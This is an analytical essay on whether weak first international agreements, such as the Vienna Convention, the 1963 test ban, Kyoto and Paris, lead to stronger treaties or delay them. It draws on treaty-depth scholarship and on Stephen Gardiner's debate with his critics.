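# Do weak first international agreements lead to stronger ones or take their place?

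## What a weak first agreement is, and the two claims made about it

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which contained no binding controls or targets. In September 1987, according to the *Vienna Convention* page of Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change, they followed it with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone. According to a Peace and Health Blog post, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026), a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force.

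Both stories began with a weak agreement, one that required little of the governments that joined it. Governments that face a grave shared danger often start this way, because a modest text is the only one that enough of them will accept. Defenders say these agreements start a process that ends in strong rules, while critics say they prolong delay by giving an appearance of progress. One critic, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, writes of "shadow solutions", measures that serve the limited concerns of those in power while passing for an answer to the real problem. The dispute arose over environmental and arms treaties and now extends to the first international agreements on artificial intelligence.

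### Depth, and why compliance says little about it

The usual measure of an agreement's strength comes from the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states "depart from what they would have done in its absence". Ideally, they would measure the share it captures of all the benefits that perfect cooperation on the issue could bring, but nobody can calculate perfect cooperation with much confidence. For a pollution treaty, depth is the emissions one would expect without the treaty minus the emissions it allows. Suppose a country emitted 130 units last year, would have fallen to 100 anyway because its old factories are closing, and signs a treaty that allows it 95. The treaty appears to cut emissions by 35 units, but its depth is only 5, the difference between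 100 and 95.

An agreement's depth is how much its text requires states to change what they were doing, whether or not they comply. A shallow agreement requires little change. Even a deep agreement can be inadequate, because the changes it requires may still fall far short of dealing with the danger.

The same treaty can be deep for one member and shallow for another. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for industrial countries, measured those targets against 1990 levels. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that the collapse of the Soviet economy after 1990 had already greatly reduced Russia's emissions by the time it ratified, so Russia complied without effort.

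Good compliance with a first agreement does not by itself show that governments are ready for a stronger one. Downs and his co-authors argued a version of this point against a group of scholars they call the managerial school, which includes Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Those scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties with hardly any threat of punishment, and that most breaches come from vague wording or lack of capacity. They took this as a model for future cooperation. Downs and his co-authors accepted that compliance was generally good but rejected the lesson. They compare it to the reasoning of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either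 place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can choose easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

Arms control provides a real example. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The Americans were not building any more at the time, and the Soviets could finish the ones they had begun. The second agreement, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Two governments can fully comply with terms like these and still do much of what they had planned.

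Low compliance doesn't show that a treaty has no effect, either. Meyer argues that a treaty may change conduct a good deal even where many members are in breach. A government may join a human rights treaty knowing that it doesn't meet the terms, so that courts and campaigners at home can use the shortfall to press later governments. A good or bad compliance record therefore doesn't show whether a first agreement is leading to a stronger one.

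### Legal force, membership and enforcement

Whether an agreement is weak is a separate question from whether it is legally binding, though people often use "weak" to mean non-binding. Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal status from the substance of its obligations and from its machinery for checking performance, all of which vary widely. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, between the United States and Russia, was fully binding. But a White House fact sheet that Raustiala quotes describes it as codifying reductions that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced, so by the measure of depth it was shallow. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had no legal force, yet in it the Soviet Union and its allies promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, which would have required them to govern very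 differently.

Making an agreement legally binding may even weaken what states commit to. *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, a commentary for the Carnegie Council, suggests that states promise less, and fewer join, when they worry about locking themselves into costly commitments. The United States stayed out of Kyoto partly because its targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented. Arguably, far more countries made pledges under the non-binding Copenhagen Accord of 2009 than would have under a treaty. A treaty can also include non-binding provisions. Bodansky (2016) shows in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that only some provisions of the 2015 treaty create legal obligations, and he thinks nobody can say definitively how much its binding character matters.

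Broad membership can also be mistaken for strength. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, notes that 58 states and the European Community attended the conference that adopted the Montreal Protocol, but only 25 states and the Community signed at once. Those signatories included most of the major polluters, which mattered more than how many signed. Breadth and depth tend to conflict because, as Raustiala remarks, the states for which an agreement would be especially deep are the least likely to take part. A long list of signatories may be a sign that the agreement doesn't require them to change anything.

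Enforcement is also separate from depth, but the two are connected in a way that affects whether weak agreements can grow. Downs and colleagues show this with a simple model of two countries that each begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more, for a while, if it keeps its own tariff up while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Countries keep to the agreement only under the threat that a breach will bring high tariffs on both sides for a time. In their example, a cut of 5 percent needs a threatened punishment of two periods. Even the harshest threat, never to cooperate again, cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

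So a shallow treaty can run smoothly with almost no enforcement, but this is no evidence that a deeper one would. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, make the related point that once states seek deeper cooperation, they fear violations by others and usually need some way to monitor one another. Downs and his co-authors admit that the argument "fizzles" if few important problems tempt states to cheat in this way, but they suspect that many do.

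### Framework conventions, soft law and ratchets

Governments have developed several forms of agreement that they mean to strengthen later. The best known is the framework convention, which Matz-Lück (2009) describes in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*. The parties to such a treaty set out objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, and leave specific targets and detailed rules to further treaties, usually called protocols. Matz-Lück warns that because states must negotiate and ratify each protocol like any other treaty, this approach is not automatically easier or more flexible than writing a single treaty.

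The number of protocols that follow a convention varies widely. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution had eight by the time Gehring wrote. The 1992 convention on biological diversity produced its first, on genetically modified organisms, eight years later. When World Health Organization members adopted a framework convention on tobacco in 2003, the plan was to negotiate protocols on advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability, according to the American Society of International Law's *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*. The parties adopted the one on illicit trade in 2012.

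Soft law is even less binding. The term covers declarations, pledges and codes that states or firms adopt without legal duty, and these make up a growing part of what governments do together. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that many of the most consequential recent agreements of the United States are non-binding in whole or in large part. *The Click-and-Commit World Order* (Durkee, 2025) describes online platforms where states, cities, companies and individuals post promises about global problems. Durkee traces this practice to the United Nations Global Compact and the Paris Agreement.

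A ratchet is a procedure meant to make each round of commitments stronger than the last. Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a new climate pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go beyond the one before. Many environmental treaties have similar procedures. Gehring observes that their designers give them standing bodies, scientific panels and procedures for adopting new obligations, and that parties frequently tighten the rules as knowledge of the problem grows. But governments can follow the procedure and leave the agreement as shallow as before if each raises its pledge only slightly or pledges what it expected to do anyway.

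### The two claims, and a third possibility

People sometimes make both claims about the same proposal. When the international law site Völkerrechtsblog introduced a debate on a possible framework convention on business and human rights, it noted that some people saw the idea as a distraction from existing efforts to write a binding treaty, while others saw it as the more promising and realistic route. Each side could cite precedents. Finding out who is right requires stating the claims in a form that evidence could count against.

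Both claims are about the chance that an adequate agreement will be in force by a certain date, with the date and the standard for "adequate" set in advance. The stepping-stone claim is that this chance is higher if governments adopt the weak agreement now than if they do not. The shadow-solution claim is that it is lower, which includes the case where the weak agreement delays an adequate one past the date but does not prevent it. The weak agreement may also make no difference, because strong rules arrive only when a cheap substitute appears or a disaster frightens voters, whatever diplomats signed years before. Participants in the dispute tend to forget this possibility, though it ought to be the starting assumption about any agreement that requires almost nothing of anyone.

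Whether a weak agreement is a shadow solution or a stepping stone can depend on when we judge it. An agreement that looks like a shadow solution after ten years, because it has reduced the pressure on governments to act, might also have been building up an inspectorate that makes a deep treaty workable after thirty. Which date matters more depends on how fast the danger grows.

A weak agreement can do direct good and still leave the world worse off if it delays a stronger one. Suppose a danger does 100 units of harm per decade, a weak agreement would prevent 5 of them, and an adequate agreement would prevent 80. Suppose also that the adequate agreement would arrive in twenty years without the weak one. The weak agreement would prevent 10 units of harm over those twenty years, but each year it delayed the adequate agreement would allow 7.5 more, so a delay of sixteen months would cancel the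 benefit. These numbers are invented, and the result would change if the first agreement were stronger or the adequate one further off. But they show how both sides can be right about the facts they cite. The 1963 treaty, which protests over the health and environmental effects of testing had helped bring about, ended most testing in the open air. That was worth having, but it doesn't show how the treaty affected the prospects of a full ban.

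### What would have happened otherwise

Each of these claims compares what happened with what would have happened if governments had not adopted the weak agreement. Social scientists call this second case the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. The order of events alone can't show whether a weak agreement led to a stronger one. The Montreal Protocol came thirty months after the Vienna Convention, and the convention may have helped bring it about, but the same people, with the same worries, might have produced the protocol anyway. The *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985), which the United Nations Environment Programme issued two months before governments adopted the convention, records that the group already had instructions to go on drafting a possible protocol on chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals.

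Past trends are a crude guide to what states would have done without an agreement, as Downs and colleagues concede about their own measure. The START treaty of 1991 cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, which looks deep compared with the earlier arms build-up, but the Soviet system that produced that build-up soon ceased to exist. Downs and colleagues liken this comparison to judging NATO by how much better Germany behaved as a member than it had during the Second World War.

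Selection effects can also create misleading patterns, when the problems that get weak agreements, or the states that join them, already differed from the rest. Suppose governments end up with strong rules on eight in ten easy problems and one in ten hard ones, whether or not they start with a framework convention, so that conventions have no effect. If governments write conventions only for the easy problems, eight in ten conventions will have a strong successor, and conventions will seem to lead to stronger agreements. If governments settle the easy problems with a strong treaty straight away and write conventions only for the hard ones, nine in ten conventions will have no strong successor, and conventions will seem to prevent stronger agreements.

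Every kind of evidence has at least some of these difficulties. Philosophers can work out what an adequate agreement would have to do and how people might deceive themselves about a lesser one, but not how often people do so. A formal model can prove that small steps lead to large ones, or to delay, when governments have certain aims and information, but it cannot prove that real governments have them. Experiments deal best with selection, because the researcher randomly assigns who is offered the weak measure first. However, the subjects are usually students or survey respondents who face small stakes for an hour or so, and nobody can randomly assign treaties to governments. Statistical studies cover many real treaties over decades and can adjust for recorded differences, but these seldom include how hard a problem was to begin with. Historical cases provide drafts and instructions, which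 the other methods lack, that show what negotiators were already trying to do. But there are few such cases, and scholars most often study the ones that became famous because of how they ended.

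## The philosophers' dispute over Kyoto and Paris

Gardiner has argued against weak climate agreements for about twenty-five years, first over Kyoto and then over Paris. He thinks climate change gives each generation a reason to make weak agreements and a further reason to overpraise them. His argument doesn't depend on diplomats lacking nerve or oil companies having too much influence, though both may be true. If he is right, praise for an agreement at the end of a summit is poor evidence that governments have dealt with the danger.

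### How a generation can solve the wrong problem

*We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner 2026) begins with a simplified model in which groups of people live one after another, with no overlap. Each group cares only about what happens in its own time, and it can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can also do something that benefits it modestly and severely harms every later group. As an invented example, suppose the activity brings 1 unit of benefit to the group that does it and 3 units of harm to each later group. Every group will go ahead. The second group inherits 3 units of harm and the fourth inherits 9, because three groups before it made the same choice. The victims can't bargain with the people who harmed them, because those people are already gone. Gardiner calls this the tyranny of the contemporary.

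Although real generations overlap and most people care about their grandchildren, climate change resembles the model because so many of its effects come late. People who burn fuel today get the energy right away, but the sea will go on rising for centuries.

People who pass burdens on in this way would rather not see themselves doing it, so they are tempted to think and talk about the problem in ways that hide what is happening. Gardiner calls this moral corruption. Stubborn doubt about well-established science is the familiar example, and extravagant praise for a weak treaty is another. He allows that some of the people caught up in this mean well.

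Gardiner then points out that governments can bring different aims to the same talks. Under stewardship, each country's leaders try to protect all its citizens, including those who will live centuries from now. Under current-generation bias, they look after only the citizens now alive, or perhaps only the older and more powerful ones. Under elite bias, political and business leaders look after their own interests over the next few elections or business cycles. Governments with any of these aims may need to cooperate, but they will want different things from an agreement.

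If every government at the talks cared only about people now over fifty, they might agree to slow warming a little over the next thirty years, build sea defences to last forty, and pay for research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Gardiner expects a policy biased towards older people to favour measures like these, along with military spending, over deep cuts in emissions. The negotiators may work hard and get exactly what they wanted. Leaders who think only about the next election need even less, perhaps just a text that everyone can sign. Neither agreement does much for someone born in 2100, and either is a shadow solution if leaders present it as a victory for future generations.

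Gardiner's argument gives a good reason to examine closely any agreement that pleases everyone who signed it. But it doesn't show that a particular agreement is a shadow solution, since sincere stewards might also sign a modest text if they could get nothing better. It also doesn't show that a shadow solution makes an adequate agreement less likely. To show that, Gardiner needs a further claim about what people do once they believe the problem is being dealt with.

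### Kyoto as caution, illusion or first step

Kyoto's targets amounted to an average emissions cut of 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States withdrew in 2001, and the other governments rescued the deal later that year with concessions to Russia and Japan. Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said they could now "look our children in the eye". In *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol* (2004), Gardiner answered that they should be wary of doing so. He thought Kyoto was at best "a prudent wait-and-see policy for the present generation" and at worst a sham that gave people a comfortable illusion of progress, which was itself a substantial obstacle to solving the problem.

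These are separate charges. If Kyoto was merely cautious, it was shallow but might not have affected what governments did later. Only the charge that it was an illusion implies that it made an adequate agreement less likely.

The evidence for caution is good, and Kyoto's defenders supplied some of it. *The Seven Myths of Kyoto* (Grubb and Depledge 2001) acknowledged that industrial countries as a group had already met the 5 percent target, because emissions in the former Soviet Union had fallen so far. The European Union also took on its target knowing, as Gardiner notes, that Germany and Britain had made or begun large cuts for other reasons. Grubb and Depledge didn't think this counted against the treaty. They argued that some countries still had a large gap to close, and that the first targets were "only the first step" in a much longer process. Kyoto provided for a series of commitment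 periods, with talks on the second to begin by 2005, and Grubb and Depledge expected each new round to bring tighter targets and more countries. Their precedent was the Montreal Protocol, which began with an inadequate 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons that governments later tightened. They predicted that abandoning Kyoto would probably lead to a long stalemate.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre gave a broader defence in *Global Warming* (2004), published in the same journal issue as Gardiner's article. She argues from experience with other environmental problems that successful cooperation will start with measures "so small as to seem inconsequential", which set up institutions and a scientific process that eventually lead to much larger efforts. She advises people who worry about Kyoto's weakness to concentrate first on persuading the United States to join. She also questions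 Gardiner's account of motives. Governments have cooperated before on problems with long time horizons, so the living apparently don't calculate their own interests as narrowly as game theorists suppose. The ozone layer, one of her examples, is a weak test of this, because its loss also threatened people alive at the time.

In a note to his own article, Gardiner had considered the view that Kyoto was a first step. He asked why, if governments saw it that way, there was not more urgency about the next step. The question is reasonable, but slow progress is weak evidence about motives, because a government may sincerely want a second step and lack the votes for it at home.

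Grubb and Depledge's forecast can at least be tested, and it did poorly. They expected binding targets that were tighter and covered more countries. In 2008 Yvo de Boer, then head of the UN climate secretariat, said Kyoto had not worked if judged by emission cuts, although he praised it as "a fabulous architecture" to build on. The Copenhagen meeting the next year ended with an accord based on voluntary pledges, and the Paris Agreement kept that approach. Governments did get wider coverage, but by letting each country set its own target. By Gardiner's figures, the countries with Kyoto targets produced about 30 percent of the world's emissions, while the Paris pledges covered more than 90 percent.

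In *The Wrong Trousers* (2007), Prins and Rayner, who directed research centres at the London School of Economics and Oxford, share Gardiner's low opinion of Kyoto, but they wanted to give up on universal treaties, while he wanted a stricter one that included everyone. They argued that Kyoto's drafters had borrowed from agreements on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons, which were "tame" problems, complicated but with a definable end. They called climate change a "wicked" problem, meaning that it involves open systems that nobody fully understands. If they are right, a stronger Kyoto would have been no better than a weak one. They proposed many smaller efforts at once, with more money for energy research and for adapting to a warmer climate.

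They also claim that Kyoto gave the public an illusion of effective action, "tranquillising political concern", and that this was perhaps its most damaging legacy. But their own history of the period fits this claim poorly. They report that climate change "rocketed to the top" of the political agenda in 2006 and 2007, when Kyoto was in force, and that there was plenty of political will. They attribute an earlier lull in attention, around the turn of the century, partly to competition from other causes, such as African poverty.

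Their other explanation fits better with high public concern. Prins and Rayner argue that Kyoto became the sole focus of effort, so political will went into a process that could not succeed. In their account, its supporters were too committed to it to admit its defects and treated talk of adaptation as surrender. An agreement could cause delay in this way without reassuring anyone. However, the best-known remark against adaptation that they quote, Al Gore's description of it as "a kind of laziness", comes from a book he published in 1992, five years before Kyoto. The hostility to adaptation may have helped shape the treaty rather than resulted from it.

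*Prins and Rayner on Kyoto* (2007), a reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objected that nobody knows what would have happened without Kyoto, or what would have happened if the United States had ratified it. The same objection applies to anyone who credits Kyoto with preparing the way for Paris.

### Paris, ten years on

In his 2004 article, Gardiner also listed what a defensible successor to Kyoto would need: a tighter global cap on emissions that falls over time, the inclusion of all countries, stricter compliance rules tied to other matters such as trade and security, and a fair division of burdens. He published this list eleven years before governments adopted the Paris Agreement, so he could not have devised it to condemn Paris.

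Gardiner finds nothing in the Paris Agreement that connects countries' pledges to its goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Nearly every country takes part, and each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last. But countries choose their own targets, often with different baseline years, and don't have to defend their share of the effort by any common measure. The parties take stock every five years, but only of their collective progress, and the committee that promotes compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". A government with a weak pledge can therefore go through the whole procedure without anyone officially telling it that the pledge is weak.

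The Paris rules against singling out individual countries are better evidence of obstruction than the rise in emissions since 2015, which shows that Paris has been inadequate. The rules might make a stronger agreement harder to reach, because it would probably need a way to identify countries that fall short, and governments could defend the existing rules as settled. Gardiner says that Paris has established many mechanisms and norms that now need to be undone, but he doesn't show that governments would have accepted stricter ones elsewhere. By his own account, the United States and China drove decisions to soften the text, and any alternative would have had to satisfy them too.

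Defenders of Paris often call it a first step. President Obama said that carrying it out would "pave the way for even more progress, in successive stages". One of Gardiner's three answers is that, after thirty years of negotiation, governments can't keep defending everything as a first step. This is a good objection to the phrase, but a defender could instead call Paris a later step, built on the experience of Kyoto and Copenhagen. The defender would then have to show that the agreements are getting stronger, which is hard because governments moved from binding targets to voluntary ones between Kyoto and Paris.

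He also says no one has good reason to think a first step must be weak, or to expect weak ones to work particularly well. He is right to ask defenders for evidence, but a lack of evidence that weak steps help doesn't show that they do harm.

Gardiner's remaining answer is that gradualism protects failing institutions. If everyone accepts that Paris is the best we can do for now, nobody has much reason to replace the institutions that prevent anything better. But Paris may be the best we can do for now. Gardiner replies that accepting the limits of current institutions would show deep pessimism about humanity's abilities. It would, but pessimism can be correct, and to show that it is mistaken here he needs an alternative that governments could be brought to adopt.

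Gardiner concedes that Paris could do some good if people committed to climate action rallied around it and built momentum, which he thinks was always its best hope. He judges that its obstacles now outweigh this benefit, but that depends on a comparison nobody has been able to make precisely.

### Baselines, and who gets the credit

The UN Environment Programme defended Paris in *Off Target*, its 2025 report on the gap between climate pledges and climate goals. Gardiner, in *Paris in a Stormy Climate* (2026), quotes the report as calling it "indisputable" that the agreement had been a pivotal driving force for climate action. The report's reasons are that projected emissions have fallen, many countries have pledged to reach net zero, governance and accountability have improved, and renewable energy has spread faster. The report also says that global emissions rose by 2.3 percent in 2024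 to a new record, and that the latest pledges have had little effect on the gap.

Gardiner focuses on the fall in projected warming, which he says is now the main argument for Paris. According to the UN's stocktake, which he quotes in his earlier paper, projected warming by 2100 fell from 3.7–4.8°C in 2010 to 3.0–3.2°C in 2015 and 2.4–2.6°C in 2022. Taken at face value, these figures are encouraging.

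Gardiner first replies that we should judge the climate process by its stated aim of preventing dangerous warming. On that measure it has failed, since UNEP now regards a breach of 1.5°C as more or less inevitable. He compares the process to a sports coach who announces before the season that the team is unstoppable, then claims success near the end because it has beaten a couple of weak opponents, even though it has no chance of reaching the playoffs.

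This is the right baseline for deciding whether Paris is adequate, but to decide whether it helped, we need to compare it with what would have happened otherwise. Paris may have missed its goal by a wide margin and still have raised the chance of an adequate agreement later.

Gardiner makes a better point about baselines when he discusses how experts report risk. Just before the Paris meeting, Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses countries' pledges, estimated that those pledges gave an even chance of keeping warming below 2.7°C. Gardiner argues that the figure to emphasise is the one with a 90 percent chance, about 3.6°C. Both figures describe the same pledges, but the lower one sounds far more reassuring, and few people outside the field would notice that warming is as likely as not to exceed it. In 2025 UNEP began to show figures for a 90 percent chance on a main graph, which Gardiner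 welcomes as a major ethical improvement. The change is also a small example of the scientific process improving with use, as DeSombre expected.

He also replies that nobody has shown that Paris caused the improvement. Countries may have pledged what they expected to do anyway. In 2019 UNEP reviewed ten years of its own reports and found that emissions were roughly at the level it had forecast if no new policies were adopted. It called 2009–2019 a "lost decade". Gardiner uses this finding against the claim that the UN process deserves credit, and it does weaken that claim. But it is weaker evidence about Paris in particular, because governments adopted the agreement only in December 2015, more than halfway through the decade.

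Gardiner should hold blame to the same standard of proof as credit. If other causes may explain the fall in projected warming, other causes may also explain why governments have done so little. He says Paris is arguably partly responsible for the present crisis because it wasted time and political attention. To show this, he would need evidence that the time and attention would otherwise have gone to something more effective.

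Another cause may be the falling price of clean energy. *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets* (Fritsch 2026) reports an objection that the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf made in 2022. Moellendorf argues that renewables have become cheaper than fossil fuels, so cutting emissions no longer means that the living pay and only later generations benefit. If that is right, the temptation at the centre of Gardiner's argument has weakened, and no special virtue is needed to resist it. Moellendorf hopes that Paris and cheap renewables together will be enough. Fritsch doubts it, arguing that companies invest where profits are high rather than where energy is cheap, and that investment in new fossil fuel projects has grown since Paris. Gardiner adds that clean energy may simply increase total energy use. All three could be partly right, in which case the price of solar panels may affect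 the outcome more than the treaty's terms do.

Shahar and Schmidtz (2026) go further in this direction in *We never had Paris*, a commentary with almost the same title as Gardiner's paper. They agree that Paris failed and that Gardiner saw it coming. But they reject his term "perfect moral storm", which describes how climate change combines several obstacles to ethical action. A perfect storm is a freak event, and they think Paris was diplomacy as usual, in which leaders change often and can easily make promises that someone else will have to keep. They say progress usually comes from people who innovate locally and for their own reasons. When Peter Singer wrote his essay on famine in 1972, over 43 percent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty. Fewer than 10 percent do today, and no global plan brought this about. Similarly, they think new technology and local policies had already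 made the ozone treaty cheap enough to accept.

Gardiner replies that he never meant his storm metaphor to describe a rare event. He regards the temptation to pass burdens on as a constant threat in human affairs, and he doubts that uncoordinated local action can deal with a problem when people's incentives work against solving it. The poverty example supports him on this point. A farmer who adopts a better seed or a worker who takes a factory job gains personally, so nobody needs to organise them. By contrast, someone who pays to prevent flooding in 2150 gets very little back.

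Shahar and Schmidtz, though, make a point about the effect of weak agreements that Gardiner doesn't fully answer. If global diplomacy normally fails at problems like this, the weakness of Paris is a symptom of that failure and may have done nothing to cause it. Gardiner himself outlines a view in which diplomacy as now practised is closer to a symptom than a primary cause. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that Paris is a substantial obstacle. It suggests that the agreement made little difference either way.

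### What would count against each side

Gardiner says that his analysis was a bold hypothesis that events could have falsified. This is partly true, since he would have been badly wrong if governments had reached a strict, well-enforced climate treaty by 2010, and some critics at the time thought him too gloomy. But people with quite different theories would also have predicted failure. Shahar and Schmidtz expect it because they see failure as normal in diplomacy, and Fritsch because capitalist markets reward companies for pushing costs onto others. The record therefore supports pessimism about climate talks better than it supports Gardiner's explanation of why they fail.

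Gardiner's explanation is harder to test because he expects shadow solutions to change over time. His 2011 book *A Perfect Moral Storm*, which he later quotes at length, set out a rough model of how the rich and powerful would act as they aged and the danger grew. It suggested very weak action for 1990–2009. For 2010–2029 he expected improved but still modest efforts, including some research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. For 2030–2049 he expected further cuts in emissions, but with most of the effort going into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering. Moderate progress since Paris therefore fits his prediction. He says a critic must show that Paris makes substantial progress of the right kind, not just some progress.

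This is fair, since a theory may predict slow improvement, but any improvement could then be counted as further evidence of a more sophisticated shadow solution. Gardiner comes close to this when he describes limited action as "a piece of cheese on a string" that keeps concerned people engaged in the process. On that description, any further action a critic cites might be treated as another lure.

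The theory's claim is about who benefits, so observation could refute it. If several rich countries in the 2030s made emission cuts that cost living voters more than those voters would ever gain, and kept them through a change of government, that would count heavily against Gardiner, because a generation that looked after only itself would not do this. Cuts that pay for themselves because renewables are cheap would not count, since a selfish generation would make those too. It would count in his favour if rich countries spent freely on sea walls and geoengineering but neglected the cuts whose benefits arrive later.

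The claim that weak agreements cause delay needs its own test, because a selfish agreement might still leave later progress unaffected. Records of governments dropping a stronger proposal because they already had Paris would be good evidence for the claim. Evidence against it would be public pressure that held steady or grew after governments signed, or governments later using the agreement's institutions to adopt something deeper. Prins and Rayner describe a surge of concern in 2006 and 2007, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that Kyoto made people complacent.

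People who believe in first steps can more easily avoid being proved wrong, because they can always say "not yet". DeSombre says that small measures will "ultimately" lead to much larger ones but sets no date, so no disappointing result can refute the claim. Grubb and Depledge made a claim that was easier to test, because they said what should come next and roughly when. This is a virtue even though their forecast turned out badly. Defenders of Paris could do the same with its five-year rounds by agreeing in advance that two successive rounds of pledges no deeper than what countries would have done anyway would count as failure. The fall in projected warming between 2015 and 2022 is some evidence that the early pledges helped, if countries made them because of Paris. The 2025 round looks bad, judging by UNEP's description of its effect.

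Gardiner and the defenders of first steps expect roughly the same modest improvement until about 2030. After that, Gardiner expects the main effort to go elsewhere, while the defenders' model requires much deeper cuts. Waiting to see who is right would mean continuing the existing process for another decade, which is the kind of delay Gardiner fears.

Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, finds Gardiner's pessimistic diagnosis apt but worries that it may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of her students accepted it and concluded that ethics has no place in climate policy, so only self-interest will work. If enough people react this way and stop pressing for fair agreements, the agreements will fail much as Gardiner predicts, and their failure will seem to confirm his theory.

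Gardiner proposes a global constitutional convention, at which delegates would design institutions to protect future generations. Bourban, in *Climate Policy After Paris* (2026), objects that new global institutions would very probably take too long, because the world can emit little more carbon and still meet its climate goals. Gardiner replies that the American constitutional convention finished its work in a few months and that the new system was in place within a few years. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because it involved just thirteen former colonies with a common language. Gardiner also says that the convention and the existing climate talks could run in parallel, and that each might improve the other's chances.

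Gardiner's 2019 article *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generations* discusses how to bring about such a convention. The leading critic of weak first steps therefore also defends small steps, though this need not be a contradiction. He objects that in Kyoto and Paris governments left out the hardest part of the problem, the claims of people who don't yet exist, and a convention would begin with those claims. But an agreement to hold a convention would require almost nothing of the governments that joined. They could attend, praise the result and leave their successors to build the institutions, and on Gardiner's account of how generations behave, they would be strongly tempted to do so.

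## How weak agreements are supposed to grow stronger

Gardiner's convention raises the same problem as Kyoto and Paris. Anyone who defends a first agreement that requires little has to explain why governments would later accept duties they refuse today. Scholars have given three main explanations. Incrementalists think taking part in a treaty changes what governments want. A second group thinks even a weak text gives campaigners, judges and other governments a standard to hold the signatories to. A third group expects many small institutions to find out what is possible and make it cheaper, so that more governments find it worth acting.

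These explanations call for different first agreements. An incrementalist wants every important government to take part, while a campaigner may prefer a clear text even if half of those governments refuse to sign it.

### Join first, accept duties later

According to the incrementalist explanation, governments with little interest in cooperating will join an undemanding treaty because it requires almost nothing of them. Their officials then attend yearly meetings, report on what their countries are doing, and read the same scientific assessments as everyone else. Gradually these officials come to see the problem as the more committed members do, and their governments become willing to take on duties they would have refused at the start. The members put those duties in writing, and the process repeats, starting from these stronger commitments.

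Framework conventions suit this method. Their general aims make them easy to join, their standing bodies hold meetings and supply the science, and their protocols add duties.

George Downs, one of the three political scientists who proposed the measure of depth, criticises this school of thought and calls its members transformationalists. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) lists the four rules they recommend for a new treaty. Nearly every state should belong. The first duties should be soft, with few targets or timetables. Decisions should need near-unanimity, and members should respond to breaches by negotiating rather than punishing. These rules reassure a hesitant government that nobody can penalise it for falling short, or add to its duties without its consent.

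The advice against punishment draws on the managerial school's view that most breaches aren't deliberate. If a government misses a target because it has no inspectors, threats won't provide them. It needs money, technical help and perhaps a clearer treaty text, and other members need open reporting to see who is struggling. The Chayeses' theory is about how states keep to the duties they already have. Transformationalists add that threats stop those duties from growing, because they frighten off hesitant states and make members guarded with one another. Some would even avoid the word "noncompliance" in treaty discussions and say "implementation" instead.

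Undemanding terms also avoid driving away large emitters the way Kyoto's binding targets drove away the United States. But *This Time is Different* (2015), a paper on the prospects for the Paris conference, argues that domestic factors influence climate policy much more than international cooperation does. If so, no treaty design will achieve much by itself.

Downs objects that the rules that bring reluctant states in also let them stop the treaty from growing stronger. When decisions need near-unanimity, a treaty can deepen only as fast as its most reluctant members allow. He gives the example of the Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union, which France and Germany formed without Britain. If they had instead brought Britain into a weak agreement that it found unthreatening, they would have had to wait for discussion to change Britain's mind, and European integration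 might have gone much more slowly.

He also relies on the argument he and his co-authors made with their tariff model, that deeper duties need stronger enforcement. When governments cut trade barriers deeply in the 1990s, they also removed the losing side's power to veto a ruling. This is a serious problem for the transformationalist design, because a treaty that starts without enforcement must add it as the treaty deepens, and can do so only with the consent of states that joined because there was none.

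Downs also doubts that meetings change minds as often as transformationalists suppose. The two Koreas have talked about unification, and Greece and Turkey about Cyprus, with little sign that the talks have changed what either side wants. Governments can also learn about a danger without a treaty, from the press and campaign groups. Downs thinks that governments more often change their position because cooperation has become cheaper. The commission that dealt with pollution in the north-east Atlantic banned oil-based drilling fluids much more easily once there was a water-based substitute. Spy satellites made arms control easier because each side could check on the other without costly and controversial inspections on the ground.

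He also responds to the managerial school. Governments partly choose how vague to make a treaty and how many inspectors to employ, so a breach that comes from vagueness or incapacity may still be deliberate. If members respond to every breach with money, others may conclude that breaches aren't urgent. Treaty bodies rarely punish anyone, but that doesn't show that punishment is irrelevant, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out.

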